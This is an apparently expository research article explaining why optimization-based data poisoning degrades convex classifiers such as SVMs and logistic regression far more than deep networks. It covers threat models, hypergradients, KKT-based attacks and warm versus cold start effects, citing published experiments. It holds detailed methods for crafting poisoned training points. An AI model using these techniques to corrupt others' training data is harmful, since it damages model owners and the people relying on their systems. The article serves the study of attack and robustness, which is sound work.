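# Why poison optimization that works on convex models falters on deep networks

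## What a poisoning attack has to optimize

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker can do this without touching the model, by putting bad examples where its owner will collect them for training, such as on a public website or in a feedback form. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters soon followed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one that worked on the filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and becomes more likely to flag legitimate messages.

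Against some models, an attacker may do better by computing the bad examples, treating the choice of data as an optimization problem. This has worked much better on simple models than on deep neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared several attacks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. One attack lowered the test accuracy of logistic regression, a simple model that gives each pixel a weight and adds up the results, by 2.53 percentage points. The same attack lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network, a small deep network built for images, by a reported 0.09 points (the printed accuracies, 99.13% and 99.02%, differ by 0.11). On 10,000 test images, that is about 250 extra mistakes for logistic regression and about ten for the convolutional network.

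The raw numbers make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because the convolutional network started with an error rate of 0.87%, against 7.65% for logistic regression. Relative to those starting points, the attack increased logistic regression's errors by a third and the network's by roughly a tenth. That difference is still large and needs explaining.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

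An *indiscriminate attack* aims to lower a model's overall test accuracy. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a model that makes errors everywhere is no longer usable, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives "untargeted" as another name. A *targeted attack* aims to change the prediction on one chosen test example. A *backdoor attack* trains the model to misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photo, so the attacker also needs a way to put the trigger on inputs after training. A backdoored model may keep its accuracy on clean inputs, so *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a separate success rate for backdoors alongside ordinary test accuracy.

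Zhao and colleagues note that deep networks can memorize a few odd examples without losing much accuracy elsewhere. That helps an attacker who wants the model to misread one photograph, but hinders one who wants errors everywhere, including on test images the attacker has never seen. The MNIST figures concern this harder, indiscriminate goal.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, distinguish attackers with perfect knowledge from those with limited knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights, which are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. An attacker with limited knowledge has to find substitutes. They may gather similar data from elsewhere, or train a *surrogate model* in place of the victim's and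 craft the poisons against that.

Experiments in this field tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot. In the MNIST comparison, Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, and lacks only the test set. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) made similar assumptions in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, where the target is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but defended assuming it as a way to study the worst case. If an attacker who knows this much still fails, ignorance of the data or the model is not the reason.

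The attacker controls only a limited number of *poisoned points*, which are training examples they have added or altered. Each has to be a valid input, with pixel values in the allowed range, and in a clean-label attack the attacker cannot change the labels either. The victim runs the training and makes the random choices involved. The *poison fraction* is the number of poisoned points divided by the size of the training set, though papers define it differently. Lu and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples, so their 3% is 2.9% of the combined data, and their 100% is half of it.

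### Adding a few points or altering all of them

Some published attacks do ruin deep networks, but they don't solve the puzzle because they perturb the entire training set. Usually a data owner does this defensively, adding faint noise to every image before release so that nobody can train a useful model on the collection. Researchers call the altered images *unlearnable examples*.

Lu and colleagues tested one such method on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, using an 18-layer network, ResNet-18. Trained on clean data, the network reached 94.95% accuracy. With noise in every training image, it reached 19.93%, not far above the 10% that guessing would give. With noise in 80% of the images, it reached 86.85%. When the researchers used the method for an ordinary indiscriminate attack, adding a small share of perturbed images to clean ones, accuracy fell by 0.19 percentage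 points.

The likely reason is that the noise gives the network a shortcut. The noise correlates with the labels, so if every image contains it, the network can fit the training set using the noise alone, without learning what a horse looks like. Clean images carry no noise, so the network has to learn the real features to classify them.

An attacker who can only add data leaves the clean examples in the training set, however much they add. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the poisoned share of the mixed data as $\lambda = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned points per clean one. Altering the whole training set is the special case $\lambda = 1$, which no finite amount of added data reaches. An attack's success at $\lambda = 1$ is not evidence that it will work at $\lambda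 = 0.03$. Attacks that overwrite a small share of the training set belong with the additive kind, since most of the data stays clean.

### The problem in symbols

Write $D_{tr}$ for the clean training data, $D_p$ for the poisoned points, and $D_{val}$ for a set of clean held-out examples that the attacker uses as a stand-in for the test set. Let $w$ be the model's weights, and let $L(D, w)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights $w$ does worse on the data $D$. The attacker's problem is

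$$\max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{val},\, w_*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_*(D_p) \in \arg\min_{w}\; L\big(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w\big),$$

with two limits on the poisons: $|D_p| \le \varepsilon\,|D_{tr}|$, so that there are not too many, and $D_p \subseteq \mathcal{C}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted examples.

The right-hand part is the *inner problem*, the victim's training, which finds weights $w_*$ that minimize the loss on clean and poisoned data together. The left-hand part is the *outer problem*, in which the attacker picks the poisoned points that make the resulting model perform as badly as possible on held-out data. A *bilevel optimization* problem is one whose outer objective depends on the solution of an inner problem.

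The two losses use different data because maximizing the training loss itself, though simpler, would not necessarily harm predictions on clean images. The training loss includes the poisoned points, so an attacker could raise it just by adding examples that no sensible model fits.

The poisoned data $D_p$ appears in the outer loss only inside $w_*$. The poisoned points are not in the validation set, so they can do harm only by changing the weights that training produces. Gradient ascent computes how the objective changes when a variable changes slightly, then moves the variable in the direction that increases the objective. But if the attacker treats the current weights as fixed, changing any pixel of a poisoned image has exactly zero effect on $L(D_{val}, w)$, so gradient ascent never changes the poisoned images.

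A model with one weight illustrates this. Suppose training picks the number $w$ with the smallest total squared distance to ten data points: nine clean ones that average zero, and one poisoned point $p$. Training then returns the mean, $w_* = p/10$. If the validation set is the single value 0, the outer loss is $w_*^2 = p^2/100$. The derivative of $w^2$ with respect to $p$ is zero if $w$ is held fixed, but $p/50$ if the attacker accounts for how training responds to $p$. Moving $p$ further from zero therefore does more harm. The loss grows without limit as $p$ does, which is one reason the attack needs the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$.

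In general the chain rule supplies the missing derivative:

$$\frac{d L(D_{val}, w_*)}{d D_p} \;=\; \frac{\partial L(D_{val}, w_*)}{\partial w_*}\,\cdot\,\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}.$$

This product is the *hypergradient*, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the poisoned points, taken through training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "metagradient". The factor $\partial L/\partial w_*$ is easy to compute because it is the kind of gradient that training computes anyway. The hard factor is $\partial w_*/\partial D_p$, which describes how the trained weights would change if the poisons changed slightly. For logistic regression on MNIST, with 7,850 weights and 784 pixels per image, this factor is a matrix with about six million entries for a single poisoned image. Practical methods compute the product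 without constructing the full matrix.

### Why the shape of the training loss matters

A *convex* loss is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface never dips below the surface. Every local minimum is therefore as low as the loss can go. Logistic regression and support vector machines have convex losses. A convex loss can still have a flat bottom with many equally good solutions, as Muñoz-González and colleagues mention, but the usual penalty on large weights makes the solution unique. The same data then always give the same weights, so it makes sense for the attacker to ask how those weights respond to a small change in a poisoned point.

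A deep network's loss is *nonconvex*. It has many valleys, and training can end in many different places. The standard training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves the weights a short step downhill, and repeats this thousands of times. Where it ends depends on the initial weights and the order of the batches, which are both set by the *seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Engstrom and colleagues make training repeatable by fixing the data order and all other randomness, but a real victim picks their own seed. So for a deep network, $w_*(D_p)$ is one outcome among many, and poisons tuned to one outcome may have little effect on another.

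When the learner is convex, the attacker can determine which direction to move a poisoned point at each step of the search. But Biggio and colleagues point out that the outer objective is nonconvex even for a support vector machine, so the search can stop at a local optimum.

Two methods can compute a hypergradient. *Implicit differentiation* relies on the training gradient being zero at the solution. When a poisoned point moves, the weights must shift to keep that gradient at zero, and the method calculates this shift using the inverse of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. *Unrolling* treats the training run as one long calculation and applies the chain rule to each step.

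Implicit differentiation and unrolling give the same result in the ten-point example, where $w_*$ moves by a tenth of any change in $p$. Implicit differentiation is no longer guaranteed to be correct on deep networks, because their loss is not strongly convex, meaning curved upward in every direction. Unrolling requires a record of the whole training run, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a naive version would need terabytes of storage even for training on MNIST.

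### A robust learner or a poor search

An attack may barely hurt a network because the learner is robust, meaning that no permitted set of poisoned points would do much harm. Alternatively, harmful points may exist that the attacker did not find, because the hypergradient was wrong, the computation needed too much compute to finish, or the poisons were fitted to only one training run. In 2023, Lu and colleagues asked whether the attacks then available did little damage because they had not been optimized enough or because of some intrinsic barrier.

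A small drop in accuracy could mean that the learner is robust or that the attack is weak. A single stronger attack on the same learner, with the same budget, is enough to refute the claim of robustness. A failed attack is only weak evidence for it, because the attacker's problem is a maximum over all permitted poisons and each attack tries only a few of them. Establishing robustness requires an argument that also covers the poisons the attack didn't try.

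Such arguments do exist for simple learners. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best known attacks on linear support vector machines at a poison fraction of 3%. Error rose by less than 4 points on pairs of MNIST digits such as 6 and 9, by about 9 on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on the Enron collection of emails. They then proved, for an idealized Gaussian model of the data, that even an optimal attack can do little when the classes lie far apart with low variance and the permitted set is small. So robustness can be real, and it can come from the data as much as from the model. (By their standard an attack is effective only if the added error exceeds the poison fraction. The 2.53 points on logistic regression, for 3% poison, fall short of that too.)

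For deep networks, there was no comparable proof, only a series of weak attacks. The cases from 2012 to 2025 help distinguish the two explanations, because in several of them we can compare the attacker's calculation with the effect of retraining, and in the last a better calculation changed the result. Engstrom and colleagues observed in 2025 that standard learners "seem quite robust" to inserted data. Their attack altered 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set and cut accuracy from 92% to 78%, on a network whose training they had adjusted to suit the method. The best earlier attack, under the same limits on pixel values, had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

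## Exact gradients for support vector machines and logistic regression

For a convex learner, an attacker can compute the hard factor in the hypergradient, $\partial w_*/\partial D_p$, by differentiating an equation that the trained weights satisfy. Estimating it by changing one pixel at a time, retraining, and measuring how the weights change would take 784 retrainings for a single MNIST image.

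### The implicit gradient

Let $p$ be one poisoned point, and let $F(w,p)$ be the training loss on the clean data and $p$ together, including any penalty on large weights. At the minimum, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is zero:

$$\nabla_w F\big(w_*(p),\,p\big) = 0.$$

The equation holds for every value of $p$, since the victim trains to the minimum whatever $p$ is. So the left-hand side stays at zero as $p$ moves, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is zero as well. Moving $p$ affects the left-hand side directly, because $p$ is a training example, and also indirectly, by shifting $w_*$. Differentiating therefore gives two terms:

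$$H\,\frac{dw_*}{dp} + \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w\,\partial p} = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The mixed second derivative on the right measures how much moving $p$ would disturb the training gradient if the weights stayed put. The weights have to shift by just enough to cancel that disturbance:

$$\frac{dw_*}{dp} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w\,\partial p}.$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the validation loss gives the hypergradient. The attacker doesn't need the full inverse. They can solve the linear system $Hv = \nabla_w L(D_{val}, w_*)$ once, then multiply $-v^\top$ by the mixed derivative to get the gradient for every pixel. (Influence functions, which estimate how a model changes when one training example gets slightly more weight, have the same form.)

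In the ten-point example from earlier, let $x_i$ be the nine clean values and let the loss be half the total squared distance. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $10w - \sum x_i - p$. Differentiating again gives a Hessian of 10 and a mixed derivative of $-1$, so the formula gives $dw_*/dp = -\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot(-1) = 0.1$. If the clean values average zero, refitting after moving $p$ from 5 to 6 moves $w_*$ from 0.5 to 0.6, as predicted. The prediction is exact for a whole unit step only because this loss is quadratic. For most losses it is accurate only for very small steps, so the attacker has to recompute the derivative as the point moves.

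The derivation assumes that the minimum is unique and that $H$ has an inverse. The response of the trained weights has no single value if several sets of weights fit equally well, and $H$ has no inverse if the loss is flat in some direction. For a convex learner, the usual penalty on large weights ensures that both assumptions hold, but it also reduces the response. Adding $5w^2$ to the loss in the example raises the Hessian from 10 to 20 and halves the response to 0.05.

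The formula also requires training to reach the minimum. Suppose the victim in the unpenalized example starts at $w = 0$ and takes one gradient descent step with step size 0.05. The weight is then $0.05p$, so its true response to $p$ is 0.05, while the formula gives 0.1, the response at the minimum. After a second step, the true response is 0.075.

### Differentiating a support vector machine

A support vector machine doesn't quite fit this derivation because its loss function, the hinge loss, has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist. The hinge loss is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary and rises linearly for the rest. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem by differentiating the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which identify the optimal solution.

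These conditions sort the training examples by the weight $\alpha_i$ that each carries in the solution, between zero and a cap $C$. Reserve points lie safely outside the margin and carry no weight. Error support vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and carry the full weight $C$. Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin's edge, with weights in between. As the attacker moves a poisoned point, every margin support vector must stay on the edge, and the total weights of the two classes must stay equal. Differentiating those two requirements gives a pair of linear equations:

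$$Q_{SS}\,\alpha_S' + y_S\,b' = -\alpha_c\,Q_{Sc}', \qquad y_S^\top \alpha_S' = 0.$$

A prime marks the rate of change as the poisoned point $c$ moves. The vectors $\alpha_S$ and $y_S$ hold the weights and labels of the margin support vectors, $\alpha_c$ is the poisoned point's weight, and $b$ is the boundary's offset. $Q_{SS}$ holds the similarity between each pair of margin support vectors, with a sign that depends on their labels, and $Q_{Sc}$ holds the same quantity between each margin support vector and the poisoned point. The solution for $\alpha_S'$ and $b'$ is again the negative of an inverse matrix times a disturbance.

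The formula is valid only while no example changes group, so Biggio and colleagues moved the poisoned point in small fixed steps and updated the trained solution after each one. The gradient also contains the factor $\alpha_c$, the poisoned point's weight, which falls to zero if the point drifts into the reserve group. The gradient then vanishes and the search stops. To avoid this, the attacker starts with a copy of a real example from deep in its original class's region and flips the copy's label.

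They tested the attack on three pairs of MNIST digits, 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the classification error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Flipping the label alone caused much less error, so the gradient optimization contributed substantially to the increase. The changes to the images also make visual sense, since the attack straightened the foot of a 7 labeled 1 and rounded the lower part of a 9 labeled 8.

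These numbers come from example runs rather than averages, and the training set had only 100 images. When Biggio and colleagues added more poison points and averaged over many random training sets, the error grew steadily with the share of poison, but with high variance.

### A wider class of learners

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) generalized the approach by replacing the victim's training problem with its KKT conditions, which turns two nested problems into a single problem with constraints. This replacement relies on convexity, because any weights that satisfy the conditions of a convex problem are a minimum. For a nonconvex learner, the conditions can also hold at a saddle point or a poor local minimum that the victim's training might never reach.

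The gradient then comes from the implicit function theorem. If the conditions are smooth and their matrix of derivatives is invertible, the trained weights are a smooth function of the data, at least for small changes. The attacker's edits must also be continuous, so this works for changes to pixel values but not to class labels.

Logistic regression satisfies all of this. Leaving out the offset term, and writing $\sigma_i$ for the probability that the model assigns to the label of example $i$, the two ingredients are

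$$H = \sum_i \sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,x_i x_i^\top + \mu I, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w\,\partial x_p} = \sigma_p(1-\sigma_p)\,x_p w^\top - (1-\sigma_p)\,y_p I .$$

The sum in $H$ has no negative curvature in any direction, and the penalty $\mu$ adds positive curvature in every direction, so $H$ is always invertible. Both terms of the mixed derivative contain the factor $1-\sigma_p$, which is close to zero when the model fits the poisoned point confidently. Such a point therefore has almost no influence, much like a reserve point in a support vector machine.

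Mei and Zhu's attackers edit existing examples instead of adding new ones, and they aim for particular weights rather than low accuracy. In one experiment, the attacker wants a support vector machine trained on 1,600 wines to treat alcohol as the only sign of quality. Mei and Zhu measure the attacker's "effort" with a score based on the squared size of the edits. The attack reached the chosen weights with an effort of 370, while a simple baseline needed 515. In another experiment, the attacker wants a logistic-regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The attack's effort was 232, and the baseline's was 390.

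The third example is a linear regression on the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line falls by 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide the warming trend. Here the best attack has an exact formula and needs no search. Minimizing the squared size of the changes spreads them over many years, while minimizing their total absolute size confines them to one year.

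### Why an exact gradient can still lead to a weak attack

An attacker who follows the exact gradient at every step can still end at a local maximum that is not the highest one. In the ten-point example the attacker maximizes $p^2/100$, a bowl-shaped function. If $p$ can range from $-4$ to 6, the function has a local maximum at each end. An attacker who starts at $p = 1$ climbs to 6 and causes a loss of 0.36, while one who starts at $p = -1$ stops at $-4$ and causes a loss of only 0.16.

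*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's problem as strongly NP-hard, so an efficient general solution is unlikely to exist. Some special cases are easier, and Mei and Zhu report a proof that their attack on the support vector machine is a convex problem as a whole.

In low dimensions, researchers can check how far the search falls short. Biggio and colleagues generated two-dimensional data with 25 training points per class, then mapped the damage by retraining the model with a poisoned point at each position on the plane. Gradient ascent found a good local maximum on this map. With a curved boundary, it happened to find the position with the highest classification error in the area. With a straight boundary, the damage keeps growing as the point moves away, and the search ended in a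 corner of the permitted region.

Points that far out look like outliers, and a common defense, data sanitization, removes suspicious examples before training. An attacker can respond by changing the outer objective. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add a term that penalizes detectable points, with an adjustable weight. In a synthetic regression example, a filter called TRIM, which keeps the subset of data that the model fits best, easily removed poisons built only for damage. The most damaging point in theory may therefore be a poor choice against a victim who inspects the data. When the attacker gave weight to both goals, the poisoned points stayed close to the clean data and shifted the fitted line despite the filter.

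### Attacks that skip the hypergradient

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that doesn't require a gradient through training. The attacker first picks a bad target model, such as one trained on data with flipped labels. The attacker then trains a model on the data so far and looks for the point where that model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most. Adding that point pulls the next model toward the target. The attacker repeats this until the two models are close enough or the budget runs out.

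They compared this attack with others on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, using 13,007 clean training images. They measure poison relative to the clean data, so their 30% is about 23% of the combined set. The min-max attack in the table also avoids local optima by recasting the indiscriminate attack as a problem that convex methods can solve.

| Learner | Attack | Clean accuracy | 5% poison | 15% poison | 30% poison |
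|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Gradient ascent | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Support vector machine | Min-max | 98.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| Support vector machine | Model-targeted | 98.9% | 96.2% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| Logistic regression | Gradient ascent | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Logistic regression | Model-targeted | 99.1% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 83.1% |

With 30% poison, gradient ascent lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by 2.1 points, and the model-targeted attack lowered it by 14.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent, which was so slow that Suya and colleagues added 100 copies of each optimized point, and it still took three days. For logistic regression they used ten copies, and found at smaller amounts of poison that copying weakened the attack by at most 0.3 points. The gap between the two attacks on logistic regression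 was still 12.6 points at 30% poison, so copying probably doesn't explain the gap.

The model-targeted attack's guarantee requires convexity. Suya and colleagues treat each poisoned point as one round of a game in which the learner always chooses the model that best fits all the data so far. If the loss is convex and doesn't change too abruptly, and the penalty is strongly convex, the learner's regret (its total extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight) grows no faster than order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. They measure the gap between the trained model and the target as the largest amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds the target's on any permitted example. They show that this gap is at most of order $\log T / T$, so it shrinks to zero as the attacker adds points.

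The attack is guaranteed to reach a given target model if some training data could produce it. The guarantee doesn't establish that the target is the most harmful one within the budget, because the target is chosen by a heuristic. A lower bound can also be calculated for the number of poisoned points needed to produce a given support vector machine. When aiming for 5% error on 1s and 7s, the attack used 1,737 points, while the lower bound for the model it produced was 874. A more efficient attack may therefore exist even for this simple learner.

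The success of the KKT attack, a baseline in the same experiments, depended heavily on the particular convex loss. The attack searches for poisoned points that would make the training gradient zero at the target model. For a support vector machine, this search is a convex problem, and the attack performed about as well as the model-targeted one. For logistic regression, the search is nonconvex. Aiming for 15% error on 1s and 7s with 3,907 poisoned points, the KKT attack left accuracy at 97.1%, while the model-targeted attack lowered it to 87.1%.

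In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether poisoning linear classifiers requires a bilevel attack at all. Their method places mislabeled points where examples of the other class are densest, so that a straight boundary can no longer separate the classes. The attacker estimates this density from a separate sample and needs neither the victim's training data nor the model's weights. Each poisoned image is a weighted mix of a few real ones. For MNIST, 15 real images were enough, so the attacker chooses 15 mixing weights instead of 784 pixel values.

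On pairs of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 classes, this method did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and more on some weakly penalized models. It was also much faster. Cinà and colleagues needed about 11 seconds to make 100 poisoned MNIST images, while the gradient attack took 123 to 168 seconds on a support vector machine and 261 to 460 seconds on logistic regression. For logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, their method took nine seconds and the gradient attack took as much as 4.7 hours.

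In their two-dimensional illustration, the dense region lies far from the point that would do the most damage according to the bilevel objective, so the shortcut finds different poisons from the ones bilevel optimization would choose. A linear classifier has little room to accommodate many mislabeled points, whatever their exact positions. This weakens the case that exact gradients made these models easy to poison. Still, optimization can greatly reduce the number of poisoned points needed. In Suya and colleagues' experiments on 1s and 7s, plain label flipping needed 6,510 poisoned points to reach 5% error, nearly four times as many as their attack.

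Their convergence guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, but they also tried the attack on a small three-layer network to make it misclassify 1s. To remove randomness, they trained on all the data at once and fixed the initial weights. The loss gap to the target model fell sharply, yet accuracy on 1s dropped by less than 2%, even with more than half as many poisoned points as clean ones. The attack worked once they restricted it to real images with wrong labels. But when the attacker didn't know the victim's initial weights, the damage varied widely with those weights.

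## Training problems with many solutions

The implicit gradient requires a single set of trained weights and an invertible Hessian. A deep network usually has neither, because it is *overparameterized*, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Even if training had to match a target for all ten of the network's outputs on every image, that would impose only 500,000 conditions. There are at least ten million independent directions in which a tiny step from any weights that meet those conditions leaves the fit unchanged. These directions generally trace out a connected surface of solutions, like the floor of a valley. Whether or not separate surfaces connect, a single one is enough to make the solution non-unique and the Hessian non-invertible.

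The training loss of an overparameterized model typically has infinitely many global minima, and the optimization algorithm determines which one training reaches (Varma and Hassibi, 2025, *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*). The same training data can therefore produce different trained models.

Having many solutions is sometimes harmless. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. The weights $a = b = 1$ give the same output on every input as $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$, so it doesn't matter to an attacker which pair training finds. Solutions cause trouble for the attacker when they agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs. A penalty on large weights leaves logistic regression with one solution, but it doesn't guarantee a single solution for a network. Even with the penalty, the tiny network has two, one with both weights positive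 and one with both negative.

For a classifier, the loss still slopes slightly in the low-loss region, because the usual loss approaches zero without reaching it. But the curvature each example contributes shrinks as the fit becomes more confident, as the factor $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ does in logistic regression. So without a strong penalty the Hessian is nearly singular, and its inverse, if it exists, has very large entries.

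### Two weights and one training example

The problem can be seen in a model with two weights that predicts $x \cdot w$ for an input $x$. The correct answer is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(x\cdot w - 1)^2$. The gradient with respect to the weights is $(x\cdot w-1)\,x$, so training can only move the weights along $x$. Starting from $(0,0)$ with the single training example $x = (1,0)$, training ends at $w = (1,0)$, although any weights $(1,a)$ would fit the example equally well.

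Now the attacker changes the example to $x = (0,1)$. If training continues from the current weights, the second weight rises to 1 and the first stays at 1, giving $(1,1)$. If training restarts from $(0,0)$, it ends at $(0,1)$. Both models fit the same final data perfectly, but on the input $(1,0)$ the continued model predicts 1 and the restarted model predicts 0.

The implicit gradient has the same ambiguity. At $x = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,0)$, the Hessian $H$ and the mixed derivative are both equal to

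$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no inverse. The equation for the response, $H\,\frac{dw_*}{dx} = -\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w\,\partial x}$, still has solutions, but too many of them:

$$\frac{dw_*}{dx} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ c & d\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for any } c \text{ and } d.$$

The condition of zero training gradient determines the top row, because if the first coordinate of $x$ grows slightly, the first weight must shrink by the same amount to keep the prediction at 1. The bottom row describes movement along the valley floor, which the condition leaves undetermined.

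The training procedure determines the missing row. If the attacker tilts the example to $(1, 0.1)$, the weights $(1,0)$ still fit it exactly, so continued training leaves them unchanged and $c = d = 0$. Training from scratch moves the weights along the tilted direction and ends near $(0.99, 0.10)$, so $c = 0$ and $d = 1$.

This can determine whether the attacker's search moves. Let the held-out example be $(0,1)$, again with correct answer 1. The model $(1,0)$ predicts 0 for it, with a loss of 0.5. If $d = 0$, the hypergradient is zero and the attacker stops, but if $d = 1$, the hypergradient points toward lowering the second coordinate of $x$. Moving $x$ to $(1,-0.1)$ and retraining from scratch raises the loss to about 0.60.

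### Information left in the weights

In a *cold start*, the attacker restarts training from fixed initial weights after each change to the data. In a *warm start*, they continue from the current weights. When the inner loss is strongly convex, the two give the same result if each run converges. Biggio and colleagues could therefore safely update an already trained support vector machine after each small step. For networks, the two can give different results, but attackers may prefer a warm start because a cold start requires a full training run for every change to the data.

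*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference on *dataset distillation*, which means designing a very small synthetic training set so that a model trained on it does well on a large original one. The mathematics is close to that of poisoning, but the designer minimizes the outer loss instead of maximizing it.

In one experiment, the original data formed two concentric rings, one per class, and the synthetic set had only two points, one for each ring. With warm starts, the network classified the rings almost as well as one trained on the original data, even though two points shouldn't be enough to teach a network a circular boundary. Over thousands of updates, the two points had moved around the boundary, and the network had fitted their whole path. When Vicol and colleagues trained a new network on the final two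 points, it learned a poor boundary, and retraining on pairs from earlier in the run didn't work either.

In the two-weight example, each dataset has its own line of solutions, and continued training moves the weights to the nearest point on the new line. The warm-started weights $(1,1)$ fit both the current example $(0,1)$ and the discarded example $(1,0)$. If the data keep cycling through a few settings, the weights can converge to a point that fits all of them. The weights thus accumulate information about the outer goal that the final dataset doesn't contain.

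Retraining severely reduced accuracy with real images too. The table gives accuracy on the original data after distillation to one or ten synthetic images.

| Procedure | MNIST, 1 image | MNIST, 10 images | CIFAR-10, 1 image | CIFAR-10, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% | 17.6% | 46.9% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% | 50.3% | 59.8% |
| Warm start, then retraining from scratch | 12.9% | 17.1% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

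Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The model trained on the single MNIST image was a linear classifier, so a convex loss with many minimizers is enough to produce the effect. The synthetic image's label was an adjustable mixture of the ten digits. Under warm starts this mixture kept changing, so the classifier in effect learned every digit in turn. Under cold starts the label soon settled on a mixture of three digits.

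Distillation is a harsher test than poisoning because its training set has no clean data to constrain the weights. But the effect also appeared with real images. With a learned transformation applied to 50 MNIST training images, warm starts reached 92.8% validation accuracy and cold starts 84.9%. Retraining from scratch with the warm start's transformation gave 9.2%.

An attacker who relies on warm starts may therefore see their surrogate model get steadily worse and conclude that the poisons are strong, when much of the damage is in the surrogate's weights. The victim receives only the final poisons and trains on them from scratch. A cold start removes this error but still assumes particular initial weights, and the victim's seed will give different ones. In the two-weight example, a victim who starts at $(0.5, 0)$ and trains on $(0,1)$ ends at $(0.5, 1)$, which the attacker would not predict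 with either a warm or a cold start.

### Which solution should count

When the inner problem has several equally good solutions, the classical theory of bilevel optimization selects one by assumption. The *optimistic* version selects the solution that is best for the outer objective, and the *pessimistic* version selects the worst. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the optimistic version as more tractable, since it reduces to a single-level problem under suitable convexity conditions. The pessimistic version requires a search for the worst solution at every step, which in effect adds a third level.

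Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic version fits poisoning well. If a network is large enough to fit the clean data, the poisoned points and the validation set all at once, some solution of the training problem classifies every validation image correctly. Under the pessimistic version, the attacker therefore does no damage, whatever the poisons are. Another solution fits the training data but gets every validation image wrong, so under the optimistic version the attacker succeeds completely even without adding any poisons. A strong weight penalty would narrow this range of outcomes. Without one, the poisons matter mainly through their effect on which solution training reaches, which neither version captures.

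Real victims also don't choose among solutions with the attacker's goal in mind, and they may not reach a global minimum. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) points out that requiring a global minimum assumes the inner player, here the victim, has unlimited computing power. If local minima are allowed instead, it is unclear which ones are representative.

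Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, define the solution as the point that training reaches. Their *selection map* takes the data and the starting weights and returns the end point of training, which they model as gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The map has to return a point where the training gradient is zero, and if training starts at such a point it has to stay there. For the two-weight model, the map is

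$$\phi(x, w_0) = w_0 + \frac{1 - x\cdot w_0}{\|x\|^2}\,x,$$

which gives $(1,1)$ from the start $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the start $(0,0)$ when $x = (0,1)$. Both answers are now correct, because they answer different questions.

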